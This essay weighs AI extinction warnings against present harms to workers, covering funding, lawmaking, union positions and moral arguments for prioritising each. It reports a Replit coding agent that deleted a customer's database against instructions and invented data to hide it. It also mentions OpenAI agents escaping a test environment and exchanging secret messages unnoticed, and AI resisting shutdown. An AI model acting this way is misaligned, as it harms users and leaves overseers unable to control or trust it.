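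If a funder really reasons this way, taking attention or money from present harms is part of its method. Loi and colleagues add that the people who hold these views have unusual amounts of money and access. In 2022, a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

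The fellowship shows access to power, but not that anyone else's concerns lost attention or money. The nine forums that the four senators ran in 2023 included one on the workforce as well as one on doomsday scenarios. In an informal check of job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic on one day in August 2025, Loi and colleagues also found fewer research posts on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers.

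In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and those governments discuss. They sorted 167 papers into 14 kinds of harm and risk to individuals, society and the natural world. The papers covered discrimination, privacy, and the exploitation of workers and natural resources. They argue that Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process instead gave priority to technical safety and speculative catastrophes.

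Governments had plenty of research they could have used, so the review makes it hard for them to plead ignorance. But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues counted topics only in research papers, not in the summit's or the G7's documents, so they did not measure the gap. Their structured search also stopped in July 2023, too early to show whether the warnings of that spring affected what researchers studied.

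### A summit and an executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that covered the safety of the most powerful AI models along with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of extinction diverts resources and legislators' attention. She called the order quite comprehensive.

Britain's summit opened at Bletchley Park two days later. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential danger, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said they did not mean to belittle bias or job losses, which they thought national governments and existing international talks could handle better. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it to a climate summit that spends its time on global warming and leaves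 air pollution to others.

Before the summit, the Trades Union Congress and more than 100 other organisations and individuals complained in an open letter that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The letter is good evidence that talk of extinction crowded out present harms at a single event, which had limited seats and lasted two days. It does not show that the summit reduced what Britain did for workers afterwards. If the government had no plans to regulate scheduling software, for example, the summit took away a chance to press for rules but did not stop any that were already planned.

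A later British decision supports the critics more strongly. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and explicitly narrowed its work, announcing that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the government justified the change by citing weapons, cyberattacks and crime, so concern about national security may have mattered more than fear of extinction.

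In the United States, Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. This ended both the protections against bias and the requirements for powerful models. The same people had opposed both because they wanted less regulation of any kind.

### Who gets the money?

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of AI safety, including Manifund itself. The totals below add up its figures.

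| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Ten others | about $97 million | about $402 million |
| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

These totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because the funders also give to one another. Many of the 2026 figures are planned amounts. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes AI's effects on young people. Still, the total roughly tripled in a year.

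The largest comparable commitment to present concerns is probably Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford and MacArthur. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced $500 million over five years for work on labour, democracy, education, the arts and security. That averages $100 million a year, about one-eighteenth of the 2026 total for AI safety. According to the MacArthur Foundation, the first grants came to $18 million and funded work including public education about AI, policy research and journalism. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026) offered another $10 million for community-led projects in three subject areas, one of which is labour and the economy.

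Other money fits neither group. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits, mostly to explore how AI could help with services such as housing advice and local news. That may help poor people, but it doesn't fund work to investigate or prevent harm. Lists of AI funders also leave out much of the work on present harms. For example, Italy's data-protection authority used an ordinary public budget, which no such list would include, when it fined the delivery company Foodinho.

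A large funding gap does not prove that one cause took money from the other. Grants to several of the critics' organisations grew after the 2023 warnings. In August of that year the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to the institute that Timnit Gebru founded, up from $1 million over three. In November 2023 ten foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms, and the Humanity AI pledge two years later was larger.

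Donors to AI safety might not otherwise have given their money to workers' rights. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's allocation to charities recommended by GiveWell to $1 billion, the same amount it allocated to catastrophic risks. GiveWell looks for cheap ways to save and improve lives, mostly in poor countries. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it donates the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, partly to keep its policy work free of financial interests. So if its spending on AI does divert money from helping poor people, it is more likely to reduce funding for mosquito nets than support for data labellers in Nairobi.

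One of the more believable ways for extinction work to draw expertise away from present harms is by paying people to switch fields. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people who move to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. A labour lawyer who accepted such a grant would stop representing couriers, and a foundation that wanted to hire that lawyer might have to match the offer. But nobody seems to have tracked which fields the people who switch come from.

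Experts have not settled on extinction as their main concern about AI. In a survey for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27 percent, followed by concentration of power with 24 percent and disinformation with 22 percent. Silva and Oduro counted conference papers and found that only about 3 percent were on AI safety.

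### What do lawmakers write about?

If concern about extinction dominated lawmaking, a large share of official documents should mention it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 American federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. An AI model classified the risks each document mentioned. The right-hand column counts documents that also set out detailed measures against the risk.

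| Risk | Documents that mention it | With detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Unreliable AI systems | 261 | 71 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Loss of value of human work and creativity | 16 | 0 |

AI pursuing its own goals, the scenario behind most warnings of extinction, appears in the documents almost as rarely as inequality and worse jobs. Discrimination appears more than twice as often as either topic. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of rogue AI dominates Washington. The evidence is less clear if "dangerous capabilities" also counts as talk of extinction. That category covers abilities that could help cause mass harm, such as designing weapons or hacking, and it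 appears in more than three times as many documents as inequality and worse jobs.

Hung and colleagues counted a minor proposal the same as a major order, and left out general laws that don't mention AI. Omitting them makes workers look less protected than they are, because wage and discrimination law still applies when software makes the decision. The totals also combine six years. A better test of crowding out would be whether the share of documents about jobs fell below its earlier trend after May 2023.

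Other reviews also find that governments neglect harms to people, but attribute this to a technical outlook. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which covers 135 countries, found that AI safety and security was one of the fastest-growing areas of regulation, but that much of this regulation concerned technical safeguards and gave too little attention to harms to people. Only 36 of the countries had a working way for civil society groups to take part in governing AI. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that US state policy reports overlooked data labellers abroad and tended to describe risks in narrow technical terms.

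An official who treats AI as a matter of software testing and cybersecurity can neglect data labellers without thinking about extinction at all. In that case, less talk of extinction would do little for the labellers. Including their representatives when officials write the rules would probably do more.

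## Does it matter who raises the concern?

If officials invited workers' representatives to help write the rules, most of the representatives would talk about jobs, surveillance and pay. Some would also talk about losing control of AI, which weakens the credibility claim that warnings of catastrophe deserve less belief because only privileged people raise them.

The description of those worried about AI risk as wealthy fits the people who founded and financed the study of existential risk. By 2026 it no longer fitted everyone raising the alarm, although most union programmes still did not mention catastrophe. Either way, a person's wealth is a weak reason to dismiss their warning, because it is poor evidence of whether a machine could escape control. There is more reason for doubt when someone would give the same warning whether or not it was true.

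### Who built the field?

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, an early writer on AI risk, also worried about factory workers. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, to warn that automatic machinery would cause severe unemployment and to offer the union help. In 1960 he warned in the journal *Science* that people who start a machine they can't easily stop had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

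The organised study of existential risk began later and in different circles. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, co-founded a research centre at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Musk gave the latter $10 million in 2015. The largest donors since then have been Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through Coefficient Giving.

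Funding for AI safety is still concentrated. According to Manifund's figures, three funders expected to supply nearly four-fifths of the 2026 total. One of them, the OpenAI Foundation, owned about a quarter of OpenAI after the company restructured in 2025. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. So some funders of AI safety research have also owned part of the companies they worry about.

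There is less data on the people who work on AI risk. Many come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In a 2022 survey of the movement by the research group Rethink Priorities, about three-quarters of respondents were white and about two-thirds were men. But the survey also covered people who work on malaria or farm animals, and data on race and sex can't replace data on family income.

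The people best known for raising each concern also differ. In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, Ashby lists Musk, Bostrom and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, among those leading the debate on existential risk. On near-term risks, Ashby names the researchers Joy Buolamwini, Kate Crawford and Safiya Noble, all women.

### What organised workers ask for

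The main union federations in the United States and Britain have published detailed programmes on AI that don't mention extinction. In the United States, the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* (2025) lists eight priorities, including bargaining over new technology, human review of automated decisions about pay and dismissal, and consent before companies train AI on creative work. Liz Shuler, the federation's president, calls AI "a right now issue". In a speech covered by Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'*, she described a worker who reported feeling ill, was told by an AI system to carry on or risk dismissal, and died.

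Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose member unions represent more than five million workers, came closer to the subject without taking it up. In *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy*, Cantwell-Corn noted that some leading laboratories aim to build machines that outperform humans at most tasks. The strategy also describes a Replit coding agent that deleted a customer's entire database against explicit instructions, then invented data to cover up the error. A safety researcher might call that a small loss of control, but Cantwell-Corn concluded that workers need to keep the skills to catch such failures.

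Christy Hoffman leads UNI Global Union, a federation for more than 20 million service workers in 150 countries. In Eco-Business' *Give workers a say in AI rollout, says union head*, Hoffman named the main risks as job losses, algorithmic management and poor pay for labellers and moderators in AI supply chains. Hoffman used the word "catastrophic" to describe the backlash that technology companies might face. The interviewer had asked about risks to labour rights, so Hoffman had little opportunity to discuss extinction.

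The people who label data and moderate content have the most urgent complaints:

- An international alliance of content moderators began its work by asking TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI for mental-health protections throughout their supply chains, according to UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025).
- Kenyan and German data workers compared notes and found that they shared low wages, outsourcing and poor health protection. They drew up joint demands, which appear in SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions*.
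- Joan Kinyua, founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the AI Now Institute about people who work eighteen hours a day, and about workers with nobody to complain to when a month's pay doesn't arrive. Kinyua objected to officials who call this "the future of work" when Kenyans have been doing it for ten years.

The AFL-CIO's principles, the TUC's strategy and the interviews with Hoffman and Kinyua do not address catastrophic risk, but none of them rejects it. Unions write their programmes around things they can bargain over, so leaving out a risk doesn't mean they think it is unlikely. Hanna and Bender do call the extinction scenario a fantasy, but they are academics, and union programmes don't show that workers agree with them.

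### Unions and churches that want limits on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Faith leaders signed alongside scientists, politicians and celebrities, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*. The faith leaders included Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and two American evangelical leaders, Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. The institute's own announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lists economic displacement first among the dangers and human extinction last, and names no union leader among the signatories.

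Unions did join a broader appeal the following March. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a similar ban on superintelligence, off-switches, and a rule against systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. It also calls for AI's economic benefits to be shared broadly. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute endorsed it, only five months after the AFL-CIO had published principles that didn't mention the subject. Meredith Whittaker, who was seen as one of the critics in the 2023 debate, also endorsed it.

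The declaration has 33 principles, and a union might have signed mainly for the ones on children, monopolies or legal liability. Still, an organisation that thought the industry had made up the risk of losing control of AI would probably not sign a call to ban superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, for its part, joined the AFL-CIO and other unions in signing a letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, that urged Congress to act for workers and their communities.

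Some union leaders now talk about more than jobs. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' federation, wants the government to make sure "that the human being is in charge of society", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). In June 2026, 77 years after Wiener wrote to the UAW, its president, Shawn Fain, told the union's convention that "we are in a fight for humanity". Ramseth's *We Are In A Fight For Humanity* (2026) shows that Fain's argument was mostly about who gets the gains from automation, so it is hard to count it as a warning about extinction.

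Senator Bernie Sanders, who has built a career on wages and inequality, explicitly connects workers' economic concerns with the other risks of AI. His *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* covers lost jobs, surveillance, deepfakes, electricity bills and the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity. In September 2026, loss of control became his main argument. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison.

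Sanders is a senator who is not under economic pressure himself, and he can't speak for everyone who is. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that Chrissy Lynch, who heads the AFL-CIO in Massachusetts, and other union leaders oppose a separate proposal that Sanders supports, to stop the construction of data centres, partly because it provides well-paid work. An electrician with two years of work on such a site and a call-centre agent whose employer is buying chatbots could belong to the same federation and want opposite things from it.

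Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) is harder to classify. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* reports that he said AI must be "disarmed" and that nobody may entrust irreversible, lethal decisions to it. Those remarks concern people's use of AI in war more than machines that escape control. The AFL-CIO welcomed the letter, and Shuler connected it to workers' need for unions, according to People's World's *AFL-CIO praises Pope Leo's denunciation of AI's danger*.

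### What governments signed in New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in the series that began at Bletchley Park to be held in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Its agenda had seven pillars, called "chakras", including skills, wider access to AI, energy efficiency and economic growth. The closing declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) contains nothing about extinction or loss of control. On security, it recognises the importance of industry-led voluntary measures.

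The 87 countries that endorsed the text include the United States, Britain, China and Norway as well as Ethiopia, Mozambique and Rwanda. Rich governments also signed it, so its omission of catastrophe does not show that poorer countries in particular have other worries.

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The signatories included poorer countries such as India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines. British officials had largely drafted the text, so signing it is weak evidence of how worried those governments were. The same caution applies to the declaration from the later summit that India hosted. Both texts reflect the host's agenda and wording that no government refused, so neither is a good measure of which governments fear AI most.

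### When does a belief's origin count against it?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical knowledge, but chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves in the laboratory.

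Where a belief came from matters when the main reason to accept it is that somebody holds it. A debunking argument, as the philosopher Guy Kahane set it out in 2011, has two premises: that a certain process explains why a person holds a belief, and that the process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. If both hold, the belief is unjustified unless there is other evidence for it.

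Some made-up numbers show how much this can achieve. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a danger is real. An independent engineer would warn about it 80 percent of the time if it were real and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. After hearing the engineer's warning, the listener should raise the estimate to about 17 percent:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

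Now suppose the warning comes from a company head who would give it 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger is real. The warning is then no evidence either way, so the estimated chance of danger should stay at 5 percent. People who answer "they would say that, wouldn't they?" have a reason to ignore the speaker, but not to think danger is less likely than the remaining evidence suggests.

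Wealth alone is a weak reason to dismiss someone's warnings about AI, because rich people are on both sides of the debate. The investor Marc Andreessen, a billionaire, argued in a 2023 essay that it was a basic error to think AI would decide to kill humanity. Crawford's remark about affluent white men implied that wealth leads people to warn about AI regardless of the facts, but if wealth is compatible with either opinion, it can't explain much about why a person holds one of them.

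The field's narrow make-up is a more serious problem, because people who share teachers, employers and funders may also share mistakes. Statisticians can estimate how many independent opinions a group is worth. If n people's errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their views is as informative as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 350 people who had signed the 2023 extinction statement at its launch would be worth about five independent judges. With a correlation of 0.05, they would be worth 19. Nobody knows the true figure, but a long list of names is clearly less impressive than it looks.

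Agreement also counts for less when it comes from critics who cite one another, or from the newer supporters of a ban. Endorsements from Walter Kim and Randi Weingarten, who have very different politics, show that the worry has spread widely. But neither is likely to have studied the question independently of scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, so their agreement adds little evidence that the danger is real.

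### Who gains from the warning, and who gains from dismissing it?

A financial stake is a better reason for suspicion than wealth. In a 2023 essay republished by The Wire Science, law professor Ryan Calo, Crawford's co-author in 2016, argued that AI companies could profit from talk of extinction because it costs them less than fixing bias, job losses and environmental damage, and because it advertises their product. Serazio made the same point about advertising in 2026. Calo still thought most of the signatories were sincere.

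Calo expected action against extinction to consist of vague papers, workshops and donations to computer science laboratories. That was a fair guess in 2023, but it looks wrong now. A permanent ban with prison sentences would cost AI companies far more than most rules on bias. The Sanders bill may never pass, and a milder law could still benefit the largest companies by keeping out smaller rivals. But executives who repeat the warning about extinction can no longer assume that the response will cost their companies little.

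Calo also wrote that there was no obvious path from the machine learning of the time to an AI that could get around every effort to contain it. Much of the essay's persuasiveness depends on this claim, which is about technology rather than motives. If the danger is remote, there must be another explanation for the warnings, and profit is an obvious candidate. The claim is harder to take for granted now that OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test environment, though they fell well short of defeating every safeguard. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

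Andreessen used a similar argument about motives to defend the AI industry. Borrowing an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, he compared AI safety campaigners to the Baptists who wanted alcohol banned on moral grounds, and company heads who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from the ban. Calo wanted more attention to present harms, while Andreessen wanted AI companies to build as fast as they could, so the fact that somebody profits from a warning does not seem to support any particular policy.

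Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which gives him a reason to dismiss the danger. Sanders says the industry has spent more than $185 million to keep the government from acting. The rule for warnings must therefore apply to reassurances too. If an investor would call the danger imaginary 90 percent of the time when it was imaginary and 70 percent of the time when it was real, that claim should lower the estimated chance that the danger is real from 5 percent to only about 4 percent.

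People's sacrifices for a belief are often more informative than their statements about it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the next year and refused to sign a promise never to criticise it, even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.) Someone who only wanted to promote the product would hardly have acted this way. This is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong, and former insiders can also gain attention and new jobs by warning about AI.

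Unions also have interests. The TUC (2026) argues that workers understand the practical realities and risks of their jobs in a way that boards and outside technology companies do not. Unions gain influence if ministers accept this, so the claim needs checking, just as a chief executive's does. In at least one case, there are figures to check it against.

### What do people lower down notice?

The Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers for publicly funded cases in England and Wales, introduced a system in 2016 that partly automated the assessment of barristers' claims. Managers had not consulted the case workers. The system got 19 percent of claims wrong, compared with 3 percent for case workers. Cantwell-Corn recounts that a union representative played a central part in finding the problem.

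Standpoint theory offers an explanation for cases like this. It grew out of the Marxist idea that workers can see how an economy operates in ways that owners can't, which the political theorist Nancy Hartsock applied to women in 1983. In 1986 the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote about Black women who worked as servants in white American homes. They had to learn how their employers lived and thought to keep their jobs, while the employers could get by without knowing anything about them.

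Careful supporters of the theory, such as the philosopher Alison Wylie, limit the advantage to matters that a person's position helps them see. They don't think that being poor or powerless makes a person right. People usually have to compare experiences before they see a pattern, as the Kenyan and German data workers did when they met. People in similar positions also sometimes reach different conclusions, as the unions did over data centres.

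Applied to AI, the theory gives good reason to believe Kinyua about unpaid work and case workers about a faulty payment system. It gives nobody comparable authority on superintelligence, because nobody has worked under one. A moderator in Nairobi and a professor at Oxford must both rely on arguments, experiments and reports from AI companies. Researchers who test unreleased models see more than either, but they are well paid by an interested party.

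Who works in the field is much better evidence of what it has missed than of whether its main fear is justified. Silva and Oduro's finding that papers on AI safety rarely mention race is good evidence of neglect, but it has almost no bearing on whether an advanced system would resist being switched off. An experiment showing that such a system does resist would not change the fact that Kenya's labellers have gone unheard for ten years.

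A narrow field can also overlook some kinds of catastrophe. People who have spent their careers in software may find it easier to imagine a program that outwits its makers than the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Union negotiators know a lot about how workers lose bargaining power, so they would be useful critics of that research, whatever they thought of the more sudden scenarios.

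Companies already hire low-paid workers to rate advanced AI's answers and provoke it into misbehaving. Kinyua would like to know what such work is for, and told the AI Now Institute that with that knowledge "I might have better feedback". The AFL-CIO demands protection for workers who report harms and misuses of AI. It had employers' abuses in mind, but a contractor who noticed a model hiding what it was doing would need the same protection.

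## How should present harms and possible catastrophes be weighed?

Someone who believes both Kinyua's account of unpaid data labellers and the researchers who fear losing control of AI still has to decide which problem to fund. The priority claim is that present harms to badly off people should morally come first.

Consider a hypothetical choice between two programmes that cost the same. Programme A prevents a lasting 15 percent pay cut for 10 million low-paid workers. Programme B lowers the chance that everyone dies by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, B prevents 820,000 deaths on average. That average is misleading in one way, because B has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of making no difference and a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everybody.

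With these numbers, B is better if the aim is to produce the most well-being, even if benefits to worse-off people count extra, while A is better on a strict comparison of what each person stands to lose. But if B lowers the risk by less than about a third of the stated amount, A also produces more well-being.

### Adding up everyone's welfare

Utilitarians such as Henry Sidgwick held that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being, whoever receives it. When the result is uncertain, each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

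expected welfare = p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + …

Here p is the probability of an outcome and W is everyone's total well-being if it happens.

Comparing the programmes this way requires a common unit for lost pay and deaths. Suppose a low-paid worker values a year of life at five years' pay, close to what one version of Jones's model implies for someone on half the average American income. A 15 percent pay cut for 30 years costs 4.5 years' pay (0.15 × 30), or roughly one year of life. Programme A is then worth about 10 million years of life. If people have 40 years left on average, as in Bostrom's model, programme B is worth about 33 million (820,000 × 40).

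B leads by more than three to one, but that counts only the workers' own losses. If each worker supports two other people who lose just as much, A is worth 30 million years, nearly as much as B. Very poor workers might also lose more from the same percentage cut, for example if their families had to skip meals. If they valued a year of life at less than about 1.4 years' pay, A would be worth more than B even without counting their families.

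### Giving extra weight to the worse off

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has little. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Priority View in *Equality or Priority?*, and philosophers now usually call it prioritarianism. The view concerns how badly off people are in absolute terms, not how they compare with others. Parfit's analogy was that people at high altitude struggle to breathe, and would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down.

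Prioritarianism differs from valuing equality for its own sake. Extinction would end all inequality, so someone who valued only equality would have to count that in its favour. A prioritarian would not, because ending inequality this way benefits nobody.

A prioritarian adds up f(w) across people, where w is a person's well-being and f is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. Suppose someone who would have had 70 good years dies after 30. The square root falls from 8.37 to 5.48, a loss of 2.89. For a worker who would have had the equivalent of 60 good years and loses one, it falls from 7.75 to 7.68, a loss of about 0.065. Multiplying each loss by the number of people affected gives about 650,000 for A and 2.4 million for B.

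B's lead grows slightly, to 3.7 to one, because people who die young are among the worst off over a whole lifetime. Parfit pointed out that "worse off" could instead mean worse off at the time. A worker who can't pay the rent would then count for more than a comfortable person of the same age, which helps A. But the result would reverse only if the workers' benefits had more than 3.3 times the average weight of B's benefits, and B protects those same workers and many even poorer people.

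Roughly 800 million people live in extreme poverty, and B prevents about 80,000 expected deaths among them. If A's 10 million workers are warehouse staff in Ohio, A does nothing for the world's poorest people. Under the maximin principle, which gives absolute priority to the worst off, even B's small protection for those people would therefore count for more than all of A's benefits.

Philosophers disagree about how prioritarianism should treat risk. The calculation above applies the square root to how each life turns out. Applying it instead to each person's expected well-being gives B a lead of about three to one. David McCarthy notes that early discussions of prioritarianism mostly did not mention risk, and argues that the view fails on both ethical and conceptual grounds.

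### Comparing claims one at a time

Some philosophers object to adding up benefits across people at all. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagined a worker trapped in a television transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free the worker only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. Most people think the rescue should go ahead however many are watching. No viewer suffers the combined annoyance of millions, so it seems wrong to weigh that total against the worker's pain.

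On Scanlon's view, an action must be justifiable to each person separately. As Steuwer (2021) explains in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, one natural way to apply this is to compare the strongest complaint anyone has against each option.

This comparison favours A. B gives each person a 1 in 10,000 chance of another 40 years, or about a day and a half of life on average. A gives each worker the equivalent of a year of life, about 250 times as much. A typical American would pay about $930 once for B's reduction in risk, while a worker on $20,000 would lose $3,000 every year without A.

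Curran (2022) reaches a similar result in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*. In the paper's example, a philanthropist can spend the same money either on treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or on AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives on average, but each person's share of the benefit is tiny. Curran argues that views which limit adding up benefits across people must therefore favour the patients.

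The result depends partly on whether the deaths would happen together. If the 820,000 expected deaths came from a contaminated medicine that killed people independently, close to 820,000 people would almost certainly die without B. Each would lose far more than a worker who took a pay cut, so B would be the better choice if the eventual victims' complaints counted in full. With a risk of extinction, either everyone dies or nobody does, and B will probably save no one. Curran thinks this justifies discounting each complaint heavily. But discounting them also means giving less protection against extinction than against the same expected number of separate deaths, which many people will find hard to accept.

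Steuwer discusses another difficulty, using a case from Michael Otsuka. The authorities must release a hazard over either Florida, where one named man will lose a leg, or California, where exactly one of 40 million people will die. The Californian who would die has a genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who that person is. Comparing each Californian's tiny risk with the man's leg would favour releasing the hazard over California, even though someone there would certainly die. Steuwer answers that the person with the predisposition has a full complaint against certain death. This doesn't help the case for B, because nobody knows whether there will be any victims at all.

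Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a compromise in which smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one, but only if each is large enough to be relevant to it. For example, enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could. Voorhoeve's *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* reports that 64 percent of 532 people surveyed gave both answers, though the respondents were mostly philosophers and philosophy students and did not represent the general public.

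Under Voorhoeve's test, a smaller claim is relevant if the person who holds it could permissibly put it ahead of the larger one. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, but a person may refuse to become paraplegic to save a stranger's life. For B, the question is whether a person may refuse a 1 in 10,000 risk of death when accepting it would save a stranger from a lasting 15 percent pay cut. That risk is slightly smaller than an average American's chance of dying on the roads in a year.

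I think refusing would be permissible. If so, the claims of all 8.2 billion people count together, and we should favour B. Someone who thinks a decent person would accept so small a risk should favour A. Curran's own example is much less balanced, since it compares a benefit of one in two million with almost certain death.

Strict one-by-one views also make it hard to justify ordinary precautions such as flood defences and earthquake rules, which often lower each person's risk only slightly. Curran accepts that a theory which rules out such precautions may be unworkable. Curran tentatively concludes that no moral theory can consistently protect the one person in cases like Scanlon's and also allow spending to reduce the risk of catastrophes.

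### Adding future generations

Extinction would also prevent future people from ever living. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first could rebuild and humanity might last for a very long time.

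Greaves and MacAskill (2019), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that in many decisions the best option is the one with the best effects on the very long-run future. Thornley's *Summary* of their paper separates this claim about what is best from a further claim about what people should do. If F is the expected number of future people, a cut in extinction risk of Δp gives, on average:

future lives made possible = Δp × F

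Curran reports that Greaves and MacAskill suggest a very conservative figure of 100 trillion for F. B would then add 10 billion future lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. If each life lasted 70 years, B would match A even by lowering the risk by only about one in 700 million.

There might be far fewer future people than this. If a 17 percent risk of extinction recurred every century, humanity would last about six more centuries on average. At today's rate of around 130 million births a year, about 75 billion more people would be born, and B would add 7.5 million lives. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high continuing risk makes surviving any one century less valuable. The case for enormous stakes therefore depends on the risk eventually becoming very low.

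In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) raise the moral objection that people who never exist because of AI "are not wronged by never having existed". They also draw on the African ethic of ubuntu, which they think allows some partiality towards people living now. But they think solidarity can extend across generations, so building trust among people today might strengthen concern for future people.

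Counting future generations makes B look much better, but it also makes the present suffering of workers seem negligible compared with almost any reduction in extinction risk. People who find that unacceptable have a reason to doubt counting future generations this way, or at least to doubt that governments should act on that basis alone.

### What if the risk estimate is wrong?

The 0.01 points in the example was an assumption. Nobody can measure how much a grant or law lowers the chance of extinction. Jecker and colleagues note that there are no records of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the risk, whereas there are records of past asteroid strikes.

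The table shows how much depends on this figure. For comparison, A is worth 10 million years of life in total, or one year per worker.

| Cut in risk, percentage points | Expected deaths prevented | Years of life saved | Average gain per person | Future lives, if F is 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 million | 328 million | 15 days | 100 billion |
| 0.01 | 820,000 | 33 million | 1.5 days | 10 billion |
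| 0.003 | 246,000 | 10 million | 10 hours | 3 billion |
| 0.001 | 82,000 | 3.3 million | 3.5 hours | 1 billion |
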